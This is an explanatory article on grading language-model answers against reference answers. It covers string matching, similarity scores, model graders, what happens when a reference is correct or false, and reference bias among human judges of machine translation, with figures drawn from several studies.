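# Grading model answers against reference answers, and how graders miss decisive errors

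## What grading against a reference answer involves

Reference-based grading means marking an answer by comparing it with one that somebody wrote or approved beforehand. Teachers do this when they mark from a key. Developers and testers of AI models do it on a much larger scale, because a language model can produce thousands of free-text answers in an hour.

Every case has a question, a reference answer fixed in advance, a candidate answer to be judged, and a verdict, which is either "right" or "wrong" or a score, often between 0 and 1. The grader, who gives the verdict, can be a person, but more and more often it is a language model, called a model grader or, in most of the research literature, an "LLM judge".

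### Why use a reference at all

When a tester asks a model an open question, the tester wants to know whether the reply belongs to the set of all correct answers. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe the problem this way in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, and point out that for most questions nobody can write out that set, because a correct answer has too many paraphrases. A reference answer makes grading easier because the tester writes down just one member of the set, and the grader only has to decide whether the model's reply is equivalent to it.

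Multiple choice also avoids this problem, but the options can contain clues to the answer. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model on the options alone, without the questions, and it picked the right option 41% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge with ten options per question, where guessing would get 10%.

A reference also supplies knowledge that the grader may lack. Chandak and colleagues took a model's answers to hard problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. They had DeepSeek v3, a model with 671 billion parameters, grade the answers with and without the reference, then compared its verdicts with those of a rule-based checker. On a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect, DeepSeek v3 scored 0.72 without the reference and 0.98 with it. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with the reference. On two other benchmarks,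 more than 80% of the mistakes that the strongest graders made without a reference were wrong answers marked as correct.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reaches a similar result using a different approach. Six model graders marked the same answers with varying amounts of guidance. Their consistency was 0.880 with a full marking scheme and 0.888 with only the official answer, measured by an intraclass correlation, where 1 means that all the variation comes from the answers rather than the graders. Essays were the exception, because the graders put six writers' essays within 0.04 of one another whatever guidance they had, which is far too close to tell a good essay from a bad one.

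The case for references is strongest where a question has one right answer. Chandak and colleagues kept only such questions, allowing for paraphrases, and so discarded more than half of their material. They also give a case where a reference makes grading harder. If the task is to produce a graph (a network of points and lines) that contains a loop, checking a candidate for a loop is easy, but checking whether it is the same graph as the reference can be very hard.

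### A worked example

A disease has a prevalence of 1%, meaning one person in a hundred has it. A test for it has 99% sensitivity, so it comes out positive for 99% of the people who have the disease, and 95% specificity, so it comes out negative for 95% of the people who don't. Somebody tests positive. How likely are they to have the disease?

The reference answer uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. The share of the population that is ill and tests positive is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The share that is healthy and tests positive is 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0495. Dividing the first by the sum of both gives a probability of about 17% that someone who tests positive is ill. This is low because healthy people outnumber ill people by 99 to 1, so a 5% error rate among them produces five false positives for every true positive.

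Here is the reference in short form, with two candidates.

| | Text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | By Bayes' theorem, the probability of disease given a positive result is 0.0099 / (0.0099 + 0.0495), about 17%. | Right |
| Candidate A | By Bayes' theorem, the probability of disease given a positive result is 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.05), about 95%. | Wrong |
| Candidate B | Of 10,000 people, 99 are true positives and 495 are false positives, so about 1 in 6. | Right |

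Candidate A leaves out the prevalence. Its fraction would be correct if half the population were ill, and a doctor who relied on it would tell a patient with a one-in-six chance of disease that they almost certainly had it. Candidate B doesn't mention Bayes' theorem, but its answer of 99 out of 594 is exactly one in six, which the reference rounds to 17%.

A grader who checks off what each candidate has in common with the reference will prefer A, because it names the theorem, sets up a fraction of the same shape, follows the same order and finishes with a percentage. Candidate B does none of this. These are *surface features*, properties that an answer can share with the reference without being right, such as wording, structure, length, terminology or listed steps. The missing prevalence is a *decisive error*, a difference in content that by itself makes an answer wrong or unusable.

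A grader makes a *false accept* if it passes A or gives it clearly too much credit, and a *false reject* if it fails B or gives it clearly too little. A test of graders needs both kinds of answer, because a grader that fails everything gets A right and one that passes everything gets B right. A linguist working on *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian-language benchmark, similarly sorted real grading mistakes by direction, 77 from one model grader and 96 from another. Both graders made mistakes mainly because they failed to work out whether the candidate kept the key meaning of the reference.

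### Three ways of comparing

The crudest comparison is a **string match**, in which a program checks whether the characters of the reference appear in the candidate. Inspect, testing software published by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has several versions of this. UK AISI's *Standard Scorers* describes one that accepts a candidate if the reference appears anywhere in it, another that by default looks only at the end, and a third that requires the whole answer to match. With "17%" as the reference, all three correctly reject A, but they also reject B.

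*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives an everyday example of B's problem, in which the reference is "Federal Bureau of Investigation" and the model answers "the FBI". String matching can also accept wrong answers. If the reference is 17%, a match that searches the whole text for it would accept "the answer is 95%, not 17%".

How much this matters in practice is fairly clear for false rejects. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, compared automatic matching with better verdicts across 36 models and 15 tasks. On multiple-choice tasks, exact matching put the accuracy of one model, Qwen-3 32B, almost 24 points too low and dropped it about 18 places in the ranking. (Their "better verdicts" came from a model grader as well, though human annotators agreed with it 97.5% of the time on a sample of the answers.)

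A **text-similarity score** turns the overlap between two texts into a number. BLEU and ROUGE, two old standards, count shared words and word sequences, and cosine similarity compares numerical representations of the two texts. The simplest score, F1 over words, is the harmonic mean of the share of the candidate's words that occur in the reference and the share of the reference's words that occur in the candidate.

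Each of the three texts in the table has 17 words and numbers, so the F1 score here is the number shared with the reference divided by 17. Candidate A shares 13 and scores 0.76. Candidate B shares two ("of" and "about") and scores 0.12. The wrong answer therefore scores far above the right one. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) gives a shorter example of the same failure, in which "The early Polish state" scores zero against "Poland".

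The remaining method is **judgement**, in which a person or a model reads both answers and decides. People are slow at this. Chandak and colleagues' human graders, who had web search and calculators, spent more than a minute per answer on average. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together nine countries and the European Union. Its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), gives scale and consistency as the reasons for automating the work, and tells testers to check the automatic grades against human ones on a representative sample.

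According to UK AISI's *Model Grading*, Inspect's model grader gets a prompt with the question, the model's answer and a criterion, which can be the reference answer or a sentence on what a right answer must contain. The grader replies with C for correct or I for incorrect. The tester can also allow partial credit, 0.5 by default, for answers that are close but not entirely right.

What a model grader rewards probably depends a lot on its prompt. The system in *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents* (2026) tries a string match first and calls a model grader only when the match fails. The grader's prompt requires numbers to be equal or very close and allows any wording if the core answer is the same. A grader following these instructions would fail A, and would pass B if it noticed that 1 in 6 is about 17%.

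By comparison, the sample prompt in OpenAI's *Graders* gives 1 for an exact match and 0.5 for an answer "somewhat similar in meaning", and the pass threshold is also 0.5. Candidate A might well pass under that rule. Little should be concluded from this example, though, because the prompt is only there to show the format and OpenAI is retiring the tool (*Deprecations* lists November 30, 2026 as the shutdown date for the company's Evals platform).

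Some prompts explicitly include resemblance as a criterion. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) uses a prompt in which a model rates two solutions to a maths problem on five equally weighted criteria, including whether the final answers agree and whether the solutions are similar in wording, symbols and the order of steps. This suits the prompt's purpose, which is to help detect whether a model has seen a text in training. If it were used to mark maths, it would give too much credit to a solution that resembles the reference but has the wrong final answer.

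### Do graders really do this?

The disease example shows how a grader could go wrong, but it isn't evidence that graders do. The remaining questions are whether people and models pass answers like A because they look like the reference, which graders do this, how often, and what reduces it.

There is some reason to suspect bias when a grader passes A. Earlier work that *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) builds on found that model graders favour longer answers even when these are less accurate. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), which studies clinical notes written by AI systems, argues that graders check what is present but not what is missing, and A's flaw is an omission. But a grader could also pass A because it does not understand the problem. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) calls it a *judgment bias* when irrelevant features change the verdict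 although the answer's quality stays the same, and a *judgment error* when the grader lacks the knowledge or reasoning to see a mistake. A false accept alone doesn't show which of the two occurred.

The simplest measure of how often a grader is right is accuracy, the share of its verdicts that match the true ones. (The word can also mean the share of a tested model's answers that the grader marks correct, as in UK AISI's Inspect.) Accuracy overstates how good a grader is when most of the answers are correct or most are incorrect. If 90 of 100 answers are correct, a grader that passes all of them is 90% accurate.

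Chance-corrected agreement, usually Cohen's kappa, deals with this by subtracting the agreement that two graders would reach by luck, given how often each of them says "right":

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The grader that passes everything has a kappa of 0. Scott's π, the scale in the DeepSeek v3 experiment, has the same formula with a slightly different estimate of chance. Correcting for chance can reverse which of two conditions shows better agreement. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), two sets of automatic decisions agreed in 92% of cases under one condition, with a kappa of 0.83, and in 96% under another, with a kappa of only 0.77. About 91% of the decisions in each set were yes under the second condition, so chance alone would have produced roughly 84% agreement. In *Judging the Judges* (2024), Llama-3 8B agreed with human graders on well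 over 80% of answers but had a Scott's π of only 0.59.

When a grader gives scores, rank correlation measures how closely its ordering of the answers matches the human experts'. It is 1 when the two orders are the same and around 0 when they are unrelated. It doesn't reflect how generous the grader is overall, and like the other measures it averages over many answers, so it can be high even when the grader misses many errors. It can also differ sharply between parts of the same task. In *SurveyLens* (2026), a benchmark for machine-written literature surveys, Gemini-3-Pro's rank correlation was about 0.88 for grading outlines and 0.34 for grading content.

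## Preparing the reference answer and deciding whether the grader sees it

Before grading starts, the tester has to check whether the reference is correct and allows for other acceptable answers, and decide whether to show it to the grader. Some testers can't show one. Durham University doesn't release the solutions to its physics exams, so a model that marks those exams has to do *blind grading*, which means grading without a reference. Most testers can choose, and for questions with a definite answer, the evidence favours showing the reference if it is correct.

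### What a correct reference adds

Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had five models mark the same physics answers, first without the official solution and then with it. GPT-3.5, now a very old model, wrote the answers. The 1,151 questions came from textbooks and from GCSE and A-level papers, which pupils in England take at about 16 and 18. Most of the exam questions were worth one or two marks. Three people at Durham also marked the answers, and their majority vote counted as the true mark.

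The error of a mark in this study is its distance from the true mark, divided by the marks available, so giving 1 out of 2 to a perfect answer is an error of 0.5. The mean mark of the five models had an average error of 0.127 when they graded without the solution and 0.083 when they had it. Every model improved with the solution, but by very different amounts. Claude Opus 4.5's error fell from 0.120 to 0.065, while Grok 4.1's fell only from 0.112 to 0.101. The human markers' average error was 0.051, which slightly understates their error because each of them had a vote in the majority that served as the true mark.

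The gain came from wrong or incomplete answers, where the correct solution helped the models withhold credit. On the 652 answers that deserved full marks, the error of the mean mark was 0.079 without the solution and 0.084 with it, so the solution didn't help there. By subtraction, the error on the other 499 answers must have fallen from about 0.19 to about 0.08.

Yeadon and colleagues' list of unanimous errors shows the same pattern. When grading blind, all five models gave full marks on 13 questions where the humans gave zero. With the solution, this happened on two questions. All five models also gave zero to a fully correct answer 9 times without the solution and 12 times with it.

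One of the 13 questions asked for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool. GPT-3.5 calculated the force from the water, about 4.2 million newtons, but left out atmospheric pressure, which brings the total to 28 million. Like the disease example with the missing prevalence, the answer looks sensible but lacks one decisive term. All five models accepted it until they had the solution to compare it with.

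One false accept that remained even when the graders saw the solution was on a question about the force on a cork in a jug of wine. GPT-3.5 calculated the force on the base of the jug instead, but its result of about 5,882 newtons was within about 2% of the correct 5,760, so a grader that allows some leeway for rounding would pass it. In some false rejects, the models allowed too little leeway. All five gave zero for 9.361 yards because the textbook has 9.4. Other such rejects were on estimation questions, such as how many books fit in a library, where the humans accepted any reasonable figure.

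Yeadon and colleagues explain the asymmetry by what a reference contains. It supplies a number that exposes a wrong answer, but it doesn't help a grader recognise an equivalent answer, and it may even serve as a stricter template. The first claim is convincing. The claim about a stricter template rests on three extra questions out of 1,151, and some of the extra harshness could come from the prompt wording, because only the prompt with the solution told the models to "be strict about what earns credit". It is safer to conclude that the solution didn't fix false rejects than that it caused more of them.

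Guidance was far less useful for essays. The same five models marked 55 scripts of short physics essays, and giving them the marking guidance only reduced the error of their mean mark from 13.4 to 12.9 points out of 100. Adding example essays with human marks cut it to 3.2. But the rank correlation between the models' marks and the human ones stayed near zero throughout, so the examples taught the models what marks were typical but not how to tell which essays were better. The human markers hardly agreed with one another on the order (their average rank correlation was 0.05), so the models had almost no consistent ranking to match.

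### Giving the grader more than the candidate had

In *Graders Should Cheat*, Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly for giving the grader *privileged information*, which is anything the grader sees and the candidate doesn't, such as a worked solution, guidelines for rating one particular question, or a written description of an image. Like a plain reference answer, this information is meant to supply knowledge that the grader may lack.

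They tested this on Vibe-Eval, a set of 269 questions about images, by having models choose between two answers to each question. Of the three kinds of privileged information they tried, reference answers helped most, raising the rank correlation between the model's choices and the average human rating by more than 0.20. Privileged information made the most difference on the hard questions, where Gemini 1.5 Pro's correlation tripled. Human raters also did better with it, but improved less than the models.

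Some results in *Graders Should Cheat* are not evidence for references. On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers, privileged information raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy from 88.1% to 94.4%, but that information was general guidelines, with no reference answers. For Vibe-Eval, Zhou and colleagues had a model write guidelines from the human ratings of each question, then measured how well the graders agreed with human ratings. That probably makes the guidelines look better than they would on new questions. The reference answers came with the dataset, so the figure for them doesn't have this problem.

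The best evidence on hard material is in a preprint of the same work, *Graders should cheat* (2024). Human experts compared 136 pairs of solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, and five models graded the same pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rank correlation with the experts was 0.71 when it had the official solution, 0.37 higher than without it. A simple program that only checked the final answers reached 0.60, higher than two of the five models even when they had the solution. So on problems with a checkable final answer, much of the benefit of a reference probably comes from that answer alone.

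Privileged information also reduced the grader's bias toward some surface features. Zhou and colleagues measured the share of Gemini 1.5 Pro's mistakes on Vibe-Eval that it would also have made by always choosing the longer answer. That share fell from 73.3% without privileged information to 63.6% with it, so length remained a good predictor of the grader's mistakes. The equivalent share for attractive formatting fell from 20.0% to 9.1%, while the share for preferring its own answers changed little, from 43.3% to 45.5%.

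### What happens when the reference is false

All of this assumes that the reference is right. To test the effect of a wrong reference, Yeadon and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 corrupt the official solutions in small, mechanical ways while keeping their format. It changed an answer by a factor of ten, flipped its sign, doubled the main number, replaced a zero with another value, or switched the option in a multiple-choice answer. The five models then marked the same answers again with the same prompt as before.

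The error of the models' mean mark rose from 0.083 to 0.316, about two and a half times the error without any solution. The prompt was identical, so the false solutions must account for the increase. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest error, 0.216, and Grok 4.1 the highest, 0.384. Much of the increase came from correct answers, which the models often marked close to zero. On five questions worth several marks each, all five models gave zero to an answer that the humans had marked as fully correct.

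As a safeguard, the prompt told the models to award credit for an alternative method that was "clearly correct". This evidently wasn't enough to make them check the physics when the final number disagreed with the solution. Asking DeepSeek-V3.2 to reason step by step before giving a mark reduced its error with false solutions from 0.369 to 0.253. That was still more than twice its error of 0.108 when it reasoned step by step without any solution.

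A tester could easily miss this. The rank correlation between the mean mark and the human marks was 0.885 with correct solutions and 0.772 with false ones, and many people would consider 0.772 respectable. Yeadon and colleagues take this as a sign that the models can still tell good answers from bad ones. That may be so, but the marks would be very misleading for anyone who needs to know whether a particular answer is right.

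### When graders overrule the reference

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *Judging Against the Reference*. They replaced correct references with false ones and report that model graders often disregard the reference and rely on what they learned in training.

Each question in their experiment has a true answer and a false one. Either can be the reference and either can be the candidate, which makes four pairings. For example, one question asks for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The true answer is Shere Khan, and the false one, taken from the answer to another question, is Bing Russell.

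| Reference | Candidate | Verdict that counts as accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | Correct |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | Correct |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | Incorrect |

Lee and colleagues count a verdict as accurate if it follows the reference, even if the reference is false. They argue that a grader should mark by the reference it has because facts change over time and some tests use deliberately counterfactual answers. Yeadon and colleagues instead counted following a false reference as an error.

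Thirteen models graded answers to questions from four datasets. A *random swap* replaced the reference answer with a false one taken from another question in the same dataset and of the same general type, such as a person or a number. A *plausible swap* replaced it with a mistake that GPT-5 invented and that somebody might make. The random swaps did more harm, especially on SciQ, a set of school science questions. On SciQ, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% with the original references to 49.8% with the swapped ones, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

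A score of 49.8% sounds like guessing, but GPT-4o wasn't guessing. The table splits the SciQ results for random swaps into the two pairings that have a false reference. (The split comes from a separate breakdown, and its two columns don't always average exactly to the overall figure.)

| Grader | Accuracy, original references | Accuracy, swapped references | Rejects the true answer | Accepts the matching false answer |
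|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 85.5% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 91.8% | 98.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 23.1% | 47.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 83.9% | 14.7% |
| Qwen-3-30B-think | 99.0% | 85.2% | 74.6% | 94.4% |
| Qwen-3-4B-think | 98.3% | 58.3% | 24.0% | 92.7% |

When the reference was false, GPT-4o rejected nearly every answer. It rejected the true answer because it didn't match the reference, and the matching answer presumably because it was false. To pass, a candidate apparently had to agree with both the reference and GPT-4o's own knowledge. Qwen-3-4B-think, a small model that reasons before it answers, usually passed a candidate that agreed with either the reference or its own knowledge. "Ignoring the reference" describes GPT-4o less well than Qwen-2.5-72B, which accepted the true answer 77% of the time although the reference contradicted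 it.

The last two columns can also be read as errors. A wrong reference is usually a mistake by the tester, and in that case rejecting the true answer is a false reject and accepting the answer that matches the reference is a false accept. GPT-5 scores best in this experiment because it follows the reference most closely, so it would make the most errors of both kinds when the reference is mistaken.

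Lee and colleagues have good evidence that the graders' own knowledge is responsible. When they used a grader's own wrong answer as the false reference, its accuracy was almost the same as with the original references. Graders resisted famous names more than obscure ones, and they followed the reference more readily on facts that change quickly, where their own knowledge is presumably weaker. Lee and colleagues also read GPT-4o's reasoning in 50 cases that it had graded accurately until they asked it to think step by step. In all 50, it relied on its own knowledge instead of the reference. In the Mowgli case, it wrote that the reference was incorrect and that the answer should be Shere Khan, then failed the candidate for repeating the error.

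The claim that greater capacity doesn't solve the problem is harder to accept. Size made no clear difference among models that answer without reasoning first. The drop on SciQ was 42 points for Qwen-2.5 with 7 billion parameters, 49 with 32 billion and 58 with 72 billion. But the paper's results include two large exceptions. GPT-5 lost 2 points where GPT-4o lost 49, and Qwen-3-30B-think lost 14 where the non-reasoning version of the same size lost 49. Size also seems to matter among the reasoning models, since the one with 4 billion parameters lost 40. The claim therefore holds for parameter count in older or non-reasoning models, but not for capability in general, and testers who use recent reasoning models should expect them to follow the reference even when it is absurd.

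### Why both results can hold

The two studies share only one pairing, a false reference with a true candidate, and their results for it mostly agree. GPT-4o rejected the true answer in 85.5% of these cases on SciQ and GPT-5 in 91.8%, and the five models in the Durham study similarly withheld marks from correct physics answers. Lee and colleagues report GPT-4o's worst failures when the reference and candidate are false in the same way, a pairing that Yeadon and colleagues didn't test.

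The false references also differed in how believable they were. A physics solution that is out by a factor of ten still looks plausible, and a grader would have to redo the calculation to catch the error. The models in the Durham study had to return a mark without writing out any reasoning. A grader can see without any calculation that Bing Russell is not a tiger. Plausibility also made a large difference within Lee and colleagues' data. GPT-4o's drop on SciQ was 49 points with random swaps and 22 with plausible ones, and Llama-3.3-70B's drops were 60 and 13.

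Instructions probably contributed too. The Durham prompt told models to compare the response with the solution and not to invent criteria beyond it. Lee and colleagues used a common prompt for short factual questions. It has many examples of right and wrong answers but no instructions for when the grader disagrees with the reference. Adding an instruction to judge only by the reference reduced GPT-4o's drop on SciQ from 49 points to 34. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the drop to 66, and another prompt from earlier research increased it to 74. Because the results varied this much for one model on one set of questions, no single figure for how often a grader follows its reference can apply generally.

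The remaining difference is in the models. Yeadon and colleagues used models from late 2025, such as GPT-5.2, and the closest of the thirteen is GPT-5. Reasoning models may also follow the reference more closely in both studies. DeepSeek's reasoning model had a slightly higher error with false solutions than the ordinary version (0.391 against 0.369), which counts as a failure in Durham, while the Qwen reasoning models followed swapped references more often, which Lee and colleagues count as a success. But neither group varied plausibility, instructions and models one at a time on the same questions, so how much each contributes is unknown.

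### How often references are wrong

Testers can use a deliberately false reference to measure how bad the damage can be. The likelihood of such damage depends on how many real references contain errors, and the best figures on this come from translation.

WMT, a yearly translation competition, has people mark errors in the human reference translations the same way they do in each system's translations. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) collected these records for 2022 to 2024. Depending on the language pair, between 19% and 87% of the reference segments contained at least one error, with a median of 32%. The human reference was the best translation in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three in 2024.

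Up to 87% of references had marked errors, but these percentages don't measure how many had errors that would change a grade. Many of the marked errors are matters of style, which annotators almost never considered serious. Translations are also longer than most reference answers, which leaves more room for small faults. The change in ranking may matter more, because a grader that rewards closeness to the reference will penalise any system that translates better than the reference's translator.

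Wrong names are rarer and more serious. They made up between 3% and 15% of the reference errors in the three sets of records that have a separate count for them. Kim and colleagues tested whether automatic metrics detect them by scoring the same translation against a clean reference and against a copy in which they had replaced names, for example by changing a painting by Vicente Siso into one by Pablo Picasso. A metric should at least not give the translation a higher score when the reference is wrong, but XCOMET-XXL and MetricX-24-XXL, two strong metrics trained on human quality ratings, gave it a higher score in 27% and 23% of segments.

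They did worse when fewer names had changed, at 38% and 30% for the lightest level of corruption. That is also the realistic case, since 87% of the real references with a wrong name had exactly one. The swapped names also changed the rankings of translation systems. Of 36 pairs of systems, one to three switched order under these two metrics, and up to eight did under chrF, which counts shared character sequences.

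The chrF score rose in 98% of segments, by 43 points on average, when the reference contained wrong names. This is strange because replacing a name should usually reduce the overlap between two texts. GPT-5.5 produced the altered references, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that its edits may have a distinctive style. If those edits affected chrF, they could have affected the other metrics too, so the exact percentages are less certain than the conclusion that metrics are bad at catching a wrong name.

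Kim and colleagues also studied naturally occurring errors. WMT has two human references for one language pair, so they scored one against the other, keeping only segments where the first had no marked errors. chrF's correlation with human ratings was 0.14 where the second reference was clean and −0.16 where it was flawed. XCOMET-XXL's correlation fell from 0.32 to 0.25, but a related metric that doesn't use a reference had a similar drop, from 0.34 to 0.27. XCOMET-XXL's correlation therefore probably fell because the segments with flawed references were harder to judge.

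### Auditing references and flagging conflicts

The obvious precaution is to have someone other than the reference's writer answer each question independently, then compare the two answers. This is expensive for a large test, so the tester needs a way to choose which references to check first.

Disagreement between graders can help with that choice. Yeadon and colleagues ranked the school and textbook questions by how much the five models' blind marks differed. The 20% with the widest spread accounted for 59% of the marking error. If humans marked those questions, the models' average error would fall from 0.127 on all the questions to 0.065 on the rest. The method did less well on university exams and was worse than random selection on essays. It works best where a question has one right answer, because at least one of two graders who disagree must be wrong.

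But graders that share a false reference can all be wrong together, as when every model gave zero to the five correct physics answers. A better way to find bad references is to grade each answer twice, once blind and once with the reference, and look at the answers where the verdict changes. Some of these will contain errors that only the reference exposed, as with the swimming pool, so a person has to decide which verdict is right. A correct answer that passes blind but fails with the reference typically indicates a bad reference.

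Kim and colleagues tried something similar for translation, using the gap between the scores of a metric that uses the reference and a related one that doesn't. The gap was fairly good at detecting references that contained untranslated text or belonged to another sentence, scoring between 0.85 and 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For swapped names, XCOMET-XXL's gap scored 0.52, about chance. Names therefore need their own check against the source the reference was written from, and it would be sensible to check numbers, units and dates the same way.

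A reference can also be correct but incomplete, which leads to false rejects like those Yeadon and colleagues found with rounding and estimates. The reference should therefore state what else is acceptable. For the disease question, a bare "17%" could become "about 17%; accept 16.7%, 0.17 or 1 in 6; the calculation must use the 1% prevalence". An estimation question needs a range. The swimming pool question needs a note that the total force includes the atmosphere, since without one, an answer that gives only the force of the water isn't unreasonable. The tolerance should be no wider than rounding requires. The cork example is a reason to check the method too when the result is close.

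Finally, the grader needs a way to report a conflict. Most prompts only allow it to pass or fail the candidate, so a grader that finds the reference wrong has to either follow it or overrule it without reporting the problem. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o wrote in its reasoning that the reference was incorrect, but its verdict didn't record this. A prompt could ask for separate judgments on whether the candidate matches the reference and whether the reference itself looks wrong. Neither study tested this, and it would catch little where the grader can't detect that the reference is false, as with the altered physics solutions. But it would take little extra work, and it would let a person decide whether to correct the reference and have every answer to that question graded again.

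## How human graders use a reference answer

Studies of model graders usually treat human marks as correct, as Yeadon and colleagues did with their physics answers. If a reference answer distorts human marks too, those studies compare models against a biased standard. The most direct evidence on whether it does comes from machine translation, where two groups of researchers analysed the same ratings and reached opposite conclusions.

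### The same translations with four references

*Reference bias* occurs when an answer's grade changes with how closely it resembles the particular reference the grader saw, even though its correctness stays the same. Translation is well suited to studying this bias because most sentences have many correct translations, so a researcher can change the reference and keep everything else the same.

*Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation* (Fomicheva and Specia, 2016) used Chinese news sentences that four teams of professionals had each translated into English. The four versions had little in common, with an average similarity of 0.33 on Meteor, a score from 0 to 1 that counts similar words in a similar order, with some allowance for synonyms and paraphrases.

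Twenty native English speakers, all professional translators or language researchers, rated the same 100 machine translations. They worked in four groups of five, each with a different reference. They rated how much of the reference's meaning the machine translation expressed, from 1 for "None" to 5 for "All". Five other people, who knew Chinese and English, rated the translations against the Chinese source.

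One of the machine translations was "But all this is beyond the control of you." The table gives the four references for that sentence and the average rating it received with each. The last two columns give the average rating and BLEU score for all 100 translations.

| | Reference for the example sentence | Rating of the example | Average rating, all 100 | BLEU, all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | But all this is beyond your control. | 3.4 | 1.98 | 0.165 |
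| 2 | However, you cannot choose yourself. | 2.0 | 2.34 | 0.137 |
| 3 | However, not everything is up to you to decide. | 2.0 | 2.56 | 0.168 |
| 4 | But you can't choose that. | 2.8 | 2.74 | 0.106 |

Fomicheva and Specia's main evidence is that judges agreed more when they had the same reference. Weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that counts a near miss on the scale as partial agreement, was 0.373 for pairs of judges with the same reference and 0.330 for pairs with different ones. Fomicheva and Specia conclude that the reference strongly biases human judges, and recommend rating translations against the source instead.

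That is a small gap for a strong conclusion, especially since they chose the sentences whose similarity to the machine translation varied most from one reference to another. In ordinary text the effect is probably smaller. The bilingual judges all had the same Chinese source, and their weighted kappa was only 0.336, about the same as for judges with different references. (On plain kappa, and on a version that ignores disagreements of one point, they were closer to the judges who shared a reference.)

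The example sentence may have lost marks because of a poor reference rather than bias against different wording. The ratings do look like bias, since the judges with reference 1 rated this sentence highest despite being the harshest group overall, which rules out leniency as the explanation. But the four references don't mean quite the same thing. Reference 3 allows that some things may be up to you, and reference 2 is hard to make sense of on its own. A judge rating how much of reference 2's meaning the machine translation expresses could honestly give it a 2.

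### The reply

Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017), in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, checked Fomicheva and Specia's released data and code and found mistakes in the statistics. Fomicheva and Specia had reported non-overlapping 99% confidence intervals for the two levels of agreement. They used a method similar to the bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the data and measures how much the result varies across them.

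A standard bootstrap draws samples as large as the original data and puts each item back after drawing it. The code instead drew 20 pairs of judges at a time, out of 40 pairs who shared a reference and 150 who didn't, without putting any back. It did this 50 times, where 1,000 is typical. It also made the intervals too narrow, and correcting that mistake alone made them overlap, even at the less demanding level of 95%.

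Ma and colleagues also compared the kappas of individual pairs of judges. The kappas differed significantly in 13% of comparisons between a same-reference pair and a different-reference pair, and in 12% of comparisons between two same-reference pairs, so sharing a reference made almost no difference by this measure.

These corrections remove the statistical support for the original claim, but they don't show that there is no effect. Two 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference between the averages is statistically significant.

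Their argument about the average ratings is weaker. The groups' averages ranged from 1.98 to 2.74, a gap of 0.76, while individual judges who shared a reference differed by as much as 0.97. Ma and colleagues say that ordinary inconsistency between judges could therefore explain some or all of the gap between groups. But each group's figure is an average over five judges, and such averages vary less than individual judges' ratings do.

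Within the four groups, the strictest and most lenient judges differed by 0.55, 0.66, 0.91 and 0.97. If judges who varied this much had been split into groups at random, the highest and lowest group averages would typically differ by about 0.3. They actually differed by more than twice that. This rough estimate suggests that the reference affected how strictly people marked.

The group given reference 4 gave the highest ratings, although that reference shares the fewest words with the machine translations, according to BLEU. So we can't conclude that the judges rewarded resemblance. A reference could make judges stricter for other reasons, such as being more detailed or containing mistakes.

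### A second experiment

Ma and colleagues then ran their own test on the same 100 translations and on 70 from English into Spanish. Crowd workers scored each translation from 0 to 100, once against an ordinary reference and once against a *post-edit*, a corrected version of the machine's output. Professional translators made the post-edits, and they saw the source but no reference. Each score was the average of at least 15 ratings.

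A correct translation with unusual wording needs few corrections, so it should score well against its post-edit. If it scores badly against the ordinary reference, that points to a false reject. A bad translation that resembles the reference should score badly against its post-edit but well against the reference, which would be a false accept.

The two sets of scores correlated strongly, at 0.885 for the Chinese sentences and 0.854 for the Spanish ones, whereas BLEU's correlations with the post-edit scores were 0.399 and 0.588. Very few translations scored high in one set and low in the other, and almost all of those were near the middle in both.

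Each set had one clear exception, and both were false rejects. In the Chinese set, the reference contained a mistake. In the Spanish set, the machine translated "A straightforward man" as *un hombre sencillo* (a simple man), while the reference had *un hombre sincero* (a sincere man). Ma and colleagues accept both translations as correct, though the two differ in meaning. They say two cases out of 170 are too few to show a general bias. Both cases do fit the idea that people lower a grade when the reference differs in meaning and not just in wording.

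The experiment can't rule out every kind of bias. Ma and colleagues put both sets of scores on a common scale before comparing them, so the comparison would not show whether a reference had made everybody a little stricter. Although they looked for bias in both directions, the design is poor at detecting the false accepts that matter most here. Suppose a machine translation leaves out a "not" and its post-edit only puts the word back. A reader who misses the omission when comparing the translation with the reference could easily miss it again when comparing it with the post-edit, and the translation would score high both times.

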